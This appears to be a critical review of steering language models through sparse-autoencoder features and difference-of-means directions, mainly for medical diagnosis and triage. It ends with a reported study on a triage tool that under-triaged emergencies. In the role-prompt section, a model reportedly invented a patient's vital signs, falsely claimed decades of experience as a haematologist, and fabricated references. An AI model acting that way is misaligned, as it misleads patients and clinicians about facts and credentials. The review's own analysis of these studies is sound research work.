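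Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering a perfectly trained model, even weakly, always worsens its predictions of ordinary text. They also prove that at small strengths the damage grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the damage. These results concern average performance on text like the training data, so steering can still help on questions that a model gets wrong.

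Steering may do damage partly by disrupting attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steered the attention queries in Llama-3.1-8B, which help determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Stronger steering moved attention away from important tokens, and general performance fell rapidly. In a clinical case, those tokens could include a symptom needed for the diagnosis.

The useful range of strengths may be fairly wide. Anthropic steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, accuracy on a broad exam held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Results were similar on biomedical research questions. But the features all came from one dictionary and one model, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the best strength also depends on the prompt. They recommend finding the strength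 at which the output breaks down, then choosing the most effective strength below it that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

### What a sound test needs

Any large enough change to an activation can alter an answer, so a test needs a control that makes a change of the same size in a random direction. With clamping, the control must match the actual change, which in the worked example is 3, not the clamped value of 8. Tan and colleagues match the sizes, set the strength for the agents' features on separate prompts, and report degenerate outputs on their own.

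A random direction is a fairly weak control because it is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the model uses. Steering with a real feature for the wrong concept is a harder test. If a skin-disease feature corrects as many missed heart attacks as a heart-disease feature does, the label "heart disease" does not explain the result. This is a practical concern. In Anthropic's experiments, raising the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

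As with the choice of layer, researchers need to choose the feature and the steering strength on one set of cases and report results on another. They should also count the correct answers that steering spoils, because overall accuracy shows only the net change. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 patient cases correctly. Steering corrects 30 of the wrong answers and spoils 20 of the right ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. If steering in a random direction corrects 24 and spoils 18, most of the 30 corrections could come from disturbing the model in general rather than from the chosen feature.

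*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports a similar problem, hidden by total scores, in steering against social stereotypes. In pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped answers as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated ones. Goyal and Daumé propose checking whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves behaviour closely related to the target, and whether that related behaviour survives when the inputs change. By these criteria, a triage model steered to catch emergencies should still reassure patients with minor complaints, including those who describe their symptoms in unusual ways.

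### Answers that correct themselves midway

A model can sometimes abandon a steered answer and start again. McKenzie and colleagues gave five models 38 requests for explanations, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping, and added an unrelated feature at every token the models generated. In one run, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they strengthened a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and turned to probability. The steering was still on, and the new explanation contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

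Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the restart improved the answer in about half of these, or 3.8% of the total. The four smaller models did this in under 1% of responses, and none of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. Successful restarts were most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the model too incoherent to recover.

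Reading the off-topic text is apparently enough to trigger a correction, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model, it restarted more often than the steered one (7–13.5% against 2–3%), and about 95% of its restarts succeeded.

After correcting itself, the model stays on topic even though the steering continues, which is harder to explain. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic opening, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The wording of the correction may be a stronger reminder of the question, or the model may have some internal way of resisting the steering. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features associated with self-correction, and clamping them to zero reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%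 of answers. Removing random features did not reduce successful restarts.

McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same resistance could interfere with helpful steering. But their experiments used only irrelevant features. Steering a triage answer towards urgency would produce text that is less obviously out of place, so the model might resist it less. Clinical tests should still score the whole answer, because one that begins "go to hospital" might end by advising rest.

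### The pre-eclampsia case

Lindsey and colleagues used suppression to test an explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a medical question. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name the one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

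The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active. Some of them respond most strongly to the word "pre-eclampsia", others to symptoms of the condition or general discussion of it. Lindsey and colleagues treated these features as one group and traced what influenced it. Features for pregnancy contributed most, followed by those for blood pressure, and features for the other findings contributed less. The pre-eclampsia group in turn strengthened features for further signs of the condition, including the two in the model's likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease, a competing explanation for the pain and the liver results, were also active.

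If this account is right, suppressing the pre-eclampsia features should change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues clamped these features to a negative multiple of their original values, which goes further than removing them. The features for associated symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely question was now about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This switch to the competing diagnosis is good evidence that the suppressed features represented pre-eclampsia, since general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such a sensible alternative. But the case includes no comparison with suppressing another group of features equally strongly.

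The features came from a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder, not a sparse autoencoder. In this kind of transcoder, a feature detected at one layer can contribute to the imitated feed-forward steps of several later layers. This lets researchers trace how one feature influences another, which a dictionary for a single layer can't do. They do this tracing in an imperfect replacement model that copies its attention patterns from the original, so the tracing doesn't show why the model attended to particular words. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features in the original model, so the changed answer is stronger evidence than the tracing alone.

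This case shows that such an explanation can be right, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues chose a successful example with textbook symptoms, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their other medical examples are less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model asked about chest pain, partly because of features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Each listed symptom gave those features only weak input, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing two diagnoses. To estimate how often these explanations are right, researchers would need to draw clinical cases at random, write down a prediction for each before suppressing any features, and count the failures.

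## Steering towards the right disease category

The pre-eclampsia case involved one patient and one model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a larger test, with thousands of hospital notes and eleven models. For each broad category of disease, they looked for a direction, which they call a "clinical concept center", and checked whether adding it made a model more likely to name that category.

This kind of search needs many texts with expert labels, which hospitals already produce. After almost every stay, a trained coder reads the record and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's standard list of diagnoses. Hospitals use the codes mainly for statistics and billing, but each code is also an expert's judgement of what the patient had. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV with codes from ICD-9, the version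 US hospitals used until 2015. They kept only the main code for each stay, because coders sometimes copy the others from earlier stays or add them for billing.

ICD-9 has thousands of codes, too many to expect a separate direction for each, so the study grouped them into 17 chapters, such as circulatory, respiratory and digestive disease. Capping each chapter at 1,000 notes left 8,617 notes. The study used half of them to build the directions and choose the settings, and the other half to measure the results. It tested five Qwen models and six Gemma models, with 4 to 30 billion weights. Three of these models had extra medical training.

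In the paper's list of ICD-9 chapters, the names and code ranges don't match from the seventh entry on. Codes 390–459 cover circulatory disease, for example, but the list assigns them to the sense organs. Injury and poisoning, a large chapter in any hospital, isn't named. The sense-organ group has only 89 of the 9,217 notes, which would be few for circulatory disease, so the researchers probably sorted the notes by the correct meaning of the codes and mislabelled the ranges. But the same list appears in the models' prompt. It could have conflicted with what a model had learned about ICD-9 and lowered its accuracy, which would leave more room for steering to help.

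### Building a direction from labelled notes

For each note, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the activations of all its tokens and pass the average through a public dictionary, which gives a list of feature strengths $z$. The direction for chapter $C$ is

$$v_C = W_{\text{dec}}\left(\bar z_C - \bar z_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where $\bar z_C$ and $\bar z_{\text{other}}$ are the average strengths in notes inside and outside the chapter, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the directions of all the features. If a heart-failure feature averages 3 in circulatory notes and 0.5 in the others, it contributes 2.5 units of its direction. The result is a weighted mixture of many features.

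It is also closely related to an ordinary difference-of-means direction. The decoder only multiplies and adds, so $v_C$ is the difference between the average *rebuilt* activations of the two groups. Each original activation is its rebuilt version plus a reconstruction error $e$, and therefore

$$v_{\text{raw}} = v_C + \left(\bar e_C - \bar e_{\text{other}}\right)$$

The sparse autoencoder thus acts as a filter that removes the part of the ordinary direction its dictionary fails to reconstruct. This improves steering only if the removed part did more harm than good.

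The notes must be encoded with the dictionary before the subtraction. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) investigates why encoding a finished steering vector instead can be misleading. One difficulty is that feature strengths can't be negative, while the difference between two groups often includes negative values. Even in the right order, averaging over a whole note is a little unusual, since dictionaries learn from the activations of single tokens.

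### How well the chapters can be read

At its best layer, the best single feature for a chapter had an average AUC of 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models and 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models. Probes that used the whole activation reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. The task was fairly easy because the notes kept their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so a feature often only had to respond to a disease named in the note. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the Qwen directions to questions written by patients, the AUC was 0.63 to 0.82.

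They also trained a new dictionary for II-Medical-8B, a medical version of Qwen, and built the 17 directions again. The new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the old ones. This is reassuring, given how much individual features vary between training runs, but the formula makes high similarity likely, because two dictionaries that reconstruct activations well will both give directions close to the ordinary difference of means.

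To check that the features respond to a clinical story and not just to medical words, the researchers took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many fired on other kinds of text:

| Text | Features active, of ten (Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the chapter | 10 |
| The name of a diagnosis alone | 2.0–2.7 |
| The chapter's title | 1.3–2.9 |
| Full notes from the neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
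| Sentences on geography, sport and food | 0–0.016 |

The drop from full notes to diagnosis names may partly reflect length, since a few words contain much less for a feature to respond to. The comparison with neighbouring chapters avoids this problem because both texts are full notes, but its results are hard to reconcile with the AUCs. A feature that fires on every note in its chapter and on only 3–6% of other notes would have an AUC of at least 0.94, and the best features mostly fell short of that. The neighbouring chapters may have been unusually easy to tell apart, or the 10 in the first row may be an assumption. The paper describes it as true "by construction" because the features were chosen for their high AUC, but a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a feature fires on every note.

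### Steering a multiple-choice answer

In the main steering test, a model read a discharge summary and picked the chapter of the main diagnosis from 17 lettered options. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added the direction for the *correct* chapter at the last token of the prompt. They tried every layer at ten strengths, five of them negative. They chose the best combination of layer and strength on the first half of the notes and measured its effect on the second half.

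They describe four controls:

- a random direction of the same length;
- the direction for a different chapter;
- a direction built in the same way after shuffling the chapter labels;
- the model's own output weights for the correct letter, to check that the chapter direction isn't simply a way of writing "H".

The chapter directions were almost perpendicular to the output weights (a cosine of 0.003 in Qwen3-8B-Base), and adding those weights didn't reproduce the effect. The table gives the results for random directions. The paper reports no figures from this test for shuffled labels or for wrong chapters, the most demanding of the four controls.

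| Model | Probability of correct letter, unsteered | Change in points (95% interval) | Change minus that of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.85 (6.52 to 7.19) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 46.5% | +5.15 (4.75 to 5.55) | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 42.2% | +6.92 (6.45 to 7.39) | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.06 (3.64 to 4.47) | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 11.1% | +7.80 (6.95 to 8.67) | +6.4 |
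| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 9.9% | +0.58 (0.53 to 0.62) | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 44.3% | +1.54 (1.15 to 1.94) | +1.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 48.3% | +0.57 (0.30 to 0.84) | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 32.1% | +0.15 (−0.05 to 0.36) | +3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.14 (−0.05 to 0.36) | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 49.6% | +1.93 (1.54 to 2.31) | +2.5 |

The effect is clear in the Qwen models, at 4 to 8 percentage points. In the Gemma models it is below 2 points, and the interval includes zero for two of them. MedGemma-4B did slightly worse with the chapter direction than with random ones, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute to using a dictionary from the non-medical model that MedGemma-4B was built on.

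The last column can overstate how much steering helped, because it subtracts the effect of random directions, which lowered the probability of the correct letter in several models. In Gemma-3-27B-pt, the chapter direction raised the probability by only 0.15 points and random directions lowered it by 3.2, which gives a "chapter-specific" effect of 3.3. Almost all of that effect comes from the drop caused by random directions.

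The Gemma models may also have received too little steering. In a later experiment, the typical difference between chapters had a length of 667 in Gemma-3-4B-it and 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base. If the lengths were similar here, the maximum steering strength of 100 was about a seventh of the typical difference in Gemma and more than five times that in Qwen. All six Gemma models did best at this maximum, so stronger steering might have had more effect.

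II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and scored 6.2%, close to chance, although its activations separated the chapters well. Steering at the best setting raised the probability of the correct letter from 6.2% to 13.5%. Subtracting the 1.6-point effect of random directions leaves 5.7 points, about three and a half times the random effect (the paper says thirty-five times). The activations contained the information, but the model failed to use it in this answer format, and it was still wrong most of the time after steering. Changing the format would be the first thing to try.

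### When the model writes its own diagnosis

Multiple-choice probabilities matter little to a clinician, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also had three models each write a diagnosis in their own words for 1,624 notes. They added the direction for the true chapter at every generated token and checked whether the diagnosis fell in that chapter. They set the steering strength relative to the natural difference between chapters. Without this adjustment, steering had changed only 13 of Gemma's answers, compared with 12 for a random direction.

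Steering produced 1.1 more correct answers per hundred in Qwen3-8B-Base, 2.3 in Qwen3.5-9B-Base and 1.2 in Gemma-3-4B-it. The last result could be chance (p = 0.08). The paper also gives the number of answers that changed, and from these totals one can work out how many steering corrected and how many it spoiled:

| Model | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46 | 28 | 18 |
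| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 87 | 49 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 69 | 49 | 20 |

This assumes that the paper counts only changes between right and wrong answers, which fits its p-values. For every three to five answers that steering corrected, it made two or three correct answers wrong, even though it always pushed towards the right chapter.

In all three models, steering in random directions did worse than steering towards the true chapter, and steering towards wrong chapters did worse still. This is the study's best evidence that the directions carry specific medical content.

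It is much weaker evidence that steering would help in a hospital. The experiment gives the model information about the correct chapter and then scores it on naming that chapter. Software that knew the chapter could get every answer right by printing it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reply that a real system often knows which department it serves and could steer accordingly. But a patient on an orthopaedic ward can have pneumonia, and then the steering would push the wrong way. If a correct guess gains $g$ answers per hundred and a wrong guess loses $l$, steering helps on average only when the share of correct guesses exceeds

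$$\frac{l}{g+l}$$

With a gain of 1.5, the department would have to be right more than half the time if the loss were 1.5, and more than three-quarters of the time if it were 4.5. The paper doesn't report the size of the loss.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tracked the directions over up to 2,000 tokens of generated text, and the direction for the true chapter stayed more active than the average of all 17 throughout. They take this to mean that the concept persists while the model writes, but the text itself could explain it, because an assessment of a heart patient keeps mentioning the heart.

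### Telling the model it is a specialist

A hospital could also state the department in the prompt. Another experiment assigned the model one of four roles in the prompt: a specialist in the note's true chapter, a specialist in another field, a general physician or someone outside medicine. In ten models from both families, the matching specialty raised accuracy on the multiple-choice task by 2.9 to 11.2 points compared with no role. It also moved the activations towards the matching chapter direction. The wrong specialty changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in the Qwen models and about two points in the instruction-tuned Gemma models.

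Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the models stay "internally coherent" when given a misleading role. A role prompt helped more than steering did and did little harm when the role was wrong, which is more useful for choosing between the methods. The comparison is rough because one test used lettered options and the other free text. A direct test would give the same models the same department information, either as a prompt or as a steering direction, and include cases where the department is misleading.

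Role prompts also have drawbacks, which clinicians noticed when they read longer answers. Qwen3.5-27B replied to conversations about muscles, bones and joints from HealthBench, a test of medical advice, with no role, a matching role or a different specialist's role. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the replies without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred no role to the wrong role by 50 to 20, and no role to the matching role by 41 to 23. The model once invented a full set of vital signs for a patient when given a matching role, and it claimed to be a haematologist with decades of experience when given a wrong one.

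Before seeing any ratings, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also predicted that the clinicians would prefer whichever reply had activated the musculoskeletal direction more strongly. They excluded three cases in which the model had been asked about research literature and had made up references. That left 38 cases and 228 judgments, 34 of them ties. The prediction was right in 55.7% of the other 194 judgments, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.13). It was right in 66% of the half with the larger differences in activation, and in 76% (38 of 50) of the quarter with the largest.

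The evidence for this rise is weak. Those figures imply that the prediction was right in only 45% of the half with the smaller differences. The split by size of difference was not among the paper's planned analyses, which included the overall test and a split by type of comparison. Both raters judged the same replies, so the 50 judgments aren't independent and the reported p-value of 0.0003 is too small. The raters also disagreed on 48 of 114 comparisons.

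A simpler explanation for much of the agreement is that a reply written in the role of a haematologist drifts towards blood disease, which lowers the musculoskeletal reading, and the clinicians complained about this drift. Prediction worked best in comparisons between no role and the wrong role (64%) and was at chance between no role and the matching role (48%). A count of orthopaedic words might have done as well, and is worth trying before using the reading for monitoring.

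### How this compares with simpler methods

Two large studies in 2025 had made many researchers doubtful about sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball. They compared probes trained on a dictionary's features with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. They measured what a practitioner would gain from having the feature probes as an extra option, choosing the best method for each task on validation data. With plenty of data, the feature probes were chosen for 14 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average accuracy on new data. They also didn't help when examples were few or one answer was rare. They did worse than ordinary probes when labels contained errors, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.

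*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each steered reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
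| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature chosen by its automatic description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The disease-chapter study's results mostly match these. Its probes did better than its best single features, but the gap was small in the Qwen models because the study used labelled notes to choose the features. Labelled examples also closed most of the gap in detection in *AxBench*. A plain sentence in the prompt improved accuracy more than steering did.

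Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared $v_C$ with the ordinary difference-of-means direction in three Qwen models, and $v_C$ raised the probability of the correct letter more in all three. In Qwen3-8B-Base at a strength of 30, $v_C$ raised it by 3.8 points, while the ordinary direction lowered it by 0.5. In II-Medical-8B at a strength of 100, $v_C$ raised it by 7.3 points and the ordinary direction by 4.9. In the 30-billion-parameter model at a strength of 10, $v_C$ raised it by 0.9 points, while the ordinary direction lowered it by 2.9.

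This is compatible with the findings of Wu and colleagues, who steered with one feature at a time. The chapter direction is a difference of means passed through a dictionary, so it uses the labels that made the simpler method strong. The discarded reconstruction error apparently contained something that harms the answer. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) similarly computes the difference between languages from feature strengths and describes the resulting directions as easier to control. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses a dictionary to remove noise from steering vectors built from few examples.

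The medical comparison is preliminary. It used one layer per model, and if the researchers chose that layer because $v_C$ worked well there, the ordinary direction was at a disadvantage. Each method should be tested at its own best layer and strength, and the comparison should include Gemma models.

### What later work has found

Later studies of general text suggest that *AxBench* underrated steering with single features, partly because it used poorly chosen ones. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that detect something in the input from features that change the output. Strengthening a feature that fires on the word "primary" made Gemma 2 write "school school school", while strengthening one that promotes the word "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Arad and colleagues strengthened each feature once on a neutral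 prompt and kept only those that made their associated words likely. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the steering score rose from 0.191 in *AxBench* to 0.546 at one layer, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at another.

The filter can explain only part of that rise, since Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 in their own runs without it. It also drops concepts that have no good feature, so the averages no longer cover the same concepts. The filter may not help in every setting. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared filters on a smaller Gemma model, measuring steering scores as each filter kept more or fewer concepts. Its own filter, in which a language model judges a feature by both its inputs and its effects, did 23% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the filter of Arad and colleagues, which implies that the older filter did slightly worse than no filter.

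*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is the closest parallel to the use of ICD codes. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features with the tags that people attach to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several sites, steering about matched the *AxBench* results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It still fell short of prompting. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for checking what a feature means than for improving a product.

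Researchers may also be able to rule out some features before testing them. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that how a feature's direction is positioned relative to its neighbours partly predicts how much steering the feature needs. In Qwen3-8B, this position predicted only whether a feature could be steered.

The evidence on detection has changed less. In *SwordBench* (2026), classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear classifiers on two image collections, one of them of skin lesions. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority after feature probes did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests and several other applications gave disappointing results. Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this was a poor test because an ordinary probe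 can already use everything in the activation, so even a perfect dictionary might not give better classifiers.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance, and that dictionaries are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Disease chapters are named in advance and have thousands of labelled notes each, so a dictionary has the least to add here. Peng and colleagues suggest looking instead for unknown factors that predict patients' outcomes, or for false associations that a medical prediction model has learned.

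## Steering to correct missed emergencies

Telling a patient with a dangerous drug reaction to rest at home can be fatal, a much more serious mistake than naming the wrong disease category for a past hospital stay. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether steering can correct such missed emergencies. The best of the four methods they tried corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards.

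The test used 400 short patient cases, of which three physicians had judged 144 hazardous. Not all of these hazards are emergencies. Of the 132 hazardous cases that one physician wrote, only about a third belong to categories such as obstetric emergency, anaphylaxis and overdose, while others concern skipped prescriptions, drug interactions or privacy. The prompt told each model to act as a triage assistant for a Medicaid programme, decide whether a message contained a hazard, and recommend an action or reassure. A program then searched the answer for phrases such as "call 911", "urgent care" and "call your doctor", and counted the case as flagged if it found one.

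| Model, unsteered | Hazards flagged (of 144) | Harmless cases flagged (of 256) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 65 (45%) | 40 (16%) |
| Steerling-8B | 51 (35%) | 78 (30%) |

### A model built on named concepts

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a concept-bottleneck model. Such a model makes its predictions through a layer of units whose meanings people chose before training, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features get their names afterwards. For each concept $c$, the model computes a strength between 0 and 1 from its activation $h$:

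$$a_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c \cdot h + b_c)}}$$

It then passes on the sum $\sum_c a_c e_c$, where $e_c$ is the direction for concept $c$. A user can steer the model by replacing $a_c$ with another value, without first searching for a feature.

Most of the model's 33,732 named concepts are not medical, although Basu and colleagues describe them that way. According to *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025), Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million short passages of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then grouped and merged the 14 million distinct tags into concepts such as "Orbital mechanics" and "Ancient Mesopotamian studies". Medicine accounts for 8% of the concepts, or about 2,700. The named concepts are also only part of the bottleneck. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned without labels, plus a residual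 pathway for anything neither set captures. Information about a hazard could bypass the named concepts by either route.

For each case, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts whose strengths differed most between detected and missed hazards, and set all 20 to a chosen level. These are the results for the hazards that the physician wrote:

| Change | Misses corrected (of 85) | Detections spoiled (of 47) |
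|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high level from detected cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

The hazard concepts did no better than random ones (p = 0.84). One reason may be that the selection ignored the sign of the difference, so the 20 concepts could include some that were stronger in detected cases and others stronger in missed ones. Setting them all to zero would then push the model both toward and away from detection.

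A more basic problem is that the unsteered model could barely triage. On the real patient messages, it flagged 33% of the hazards and 33% of the harmless cases. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, notes that Steerling-8B has had no instruction tuning, so it continues text and may not follow a triage instruction. Basu and colleagues also appear to have sampled its answers at random, in which case even a tiny change could produce a different answer. If a second run drew new answers at the original rate, it would correct 36% of the misses and spoil 64% of the detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 31% and spoiled 62%. A second unsteered run would have shown how many of these changes were due to chance, but the paper doesn't report one.

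The model does respond to steering when the task is to mention a concept such as tenancy law, which is much easier than noticing a danger it has overlooked. Nguyen steered it towards 100 concepts, with 20 prompts each, and a language model rated the text. The score for the concept's presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.63 to 1.37. The steering methods also differ. Nguyen injects concepts only at positions the model has not yet filled in, to protect the quality of the text, whereas Basu and colleagues describe overriding them at every position.

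### Clamping that changed nothing

The other three methods used Qwen 2.5 7B. For the second, Basu and colleagues trained their own sparse autoencoder on layer 14. This autoencoder is small and barely sparse, and its 3,695 hazard-associated features are weak evidence of how much of the model is medical. They clamped the 20 features most associated with hazard to their average level in detected cases, then to twice that level. They clamped random features as a control.

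None of these changes corrected any of the 79 misses or undid any of the 65 detections. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, because the residual stream lets information bypass any single layer. This explanation is hard to accept because the clamping changed the residual stream itself, which every later layer takes as input.

A weak intervention is at least as likely an explanation. Clamping a feature to its own average may hardly move it, and 20 features are a small fraction of the 1,455 active on each token. But the method also replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error, so some change would be expected even from a weak clamp. No outcome changed in any of the three sets of 144 answers, which suggests that the reconstruction was almost perfect or that the edit never reached the model. Basu and colleagues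 don't report how far the activations moved, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did change other Qwen models' answers with directions built from a public dictionary, so the null result probably reflects this autoencoder and this edit more than features in general.

### Steering towards the detected cases

The last two methods are nearly the same. Both take the difference-of-means direction between the hazards Qwen detected and those it missed, scale it to length 1, and add a multiple of it at the last token. Basu and colleagues call the layer 22 version activation patching, although it doesn't copy activations from another run. They call the layer 23 version a truthfulness separator vector.

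Basu and colleagues chose layer 22 using the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to an earlier layer's activation to see which words that activation would make most likely. Words such as "911" and "ambulance" never ranked near the top. Even at the last layer, their average rank was about 13,000 of 152,064 in detected cases and 16,000 in missed ones. They infer that information about the hazard is spread across the activation. But they looked only at the position before the answer begins, where a low rank is unsurprising because few written answers begin with "ambulance".

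| Direction | Strength | Misses corrected (of 79) | Detections spoiled (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Layer 22 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Layer 23 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Layer 23 | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Random | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random | 5 | 3 | 9 |

At a strength of 1, neither direction did better than a random one. Some of those changes may come from how the model chose its words rather than from steering. The 65 detections and 79 misses match the baseline run, in which the model sampled its words, while the steered runs always used the most likely word.

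The effect looks real at the stronger settings. At a strength of 5, the layer-23 vector produced a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6. At a strength of 10, the vector raised the detection rate from 45% to 56%, but there is no random control at that strength because computing time ran out.

The size of the effect on new patients is uncertain. Basu and colleagues tested the vector on the same 144 cases they used to define it, which probably overstates how well it works. Its AUC of 0.814 for telling detected from missed cases has the same problem. Each activation has 3,584 numbers, so with this few cases, a difference of means will partly separate its own two groups even if the labels are random. However, the net gain was still growing at the highest strength they tried, so stronger steering might have corrected more missed cases.

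The paper also doesn't count false alarms under steering. A vector that made Qwen recommend a doctor to everyone would correct every missed emergency without losing any that Qwen already caught. If the best setting raised an alarm in 10% of the 216 harmless cases that Qwen had correctly cleared, it would add about 22 false alarms, more than the 15 detections it gained.

### How much did the model know?

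Basu and colleagues trained probes to tell hazardous from harmless cases. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUC of 0.982. It classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, while the model's answers were correct for 70%, which is a large gap. Basu and colleagues instead subtract the detection rate of 45.1% from the AUC to get a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points. This difference has no clear meaning because an AUC is not a detection rate, so the accuracies are easier to compare.

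Some of the apparent misses came from the program that checked Qwen's answers against a list of phrases. The prompt presents each message as coming from a care coordinator, so Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which matched none of the phrases. With a refined list, the detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. About half of the misses that steering was supposed to correct were therefore probably not misses.

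Basu and colleagues argue that this affects steered and unsteered answers equally and so doesn't bias the comparison, but it does affect the vector. If half of the cases in the "missed" group contained sound advice in the wrong words, the vector may partly be a direction for addressing the patient as "you", and some of the 19 corrections may only be changes in wording.

The probe has a problem of its own, because one physician wrote most of the hazardous cases while most of the harmless ones were real messages. A classifier that knew nothing about medicine and only recognised the source would label 132 of 144 hazards and 188 of 256 harmless cases correctly. Its AUC would be

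$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

The probe does better than that, so it must detect something more. But its AUC was already 0.964 at the first layer, where the average activation over a case reflects little more than which words it contains. Cross-validation doesn't fix this, since the training and test cases have the same mixture of sources. The paper reports only the pooled AUC, not separate figures for the physician's cases and the real messages. The AUC within the physician's 132 hazardous and 68 harmless cases would be a much better measure of what the model encodes about danger.

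### The dispute over the 51.6% figure

How researchers collect answers is also in question for the best-known result on AI triage. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave the tool 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations. It under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, rating them as less urgent than they were. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and of impending respiratory failure, it advised the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

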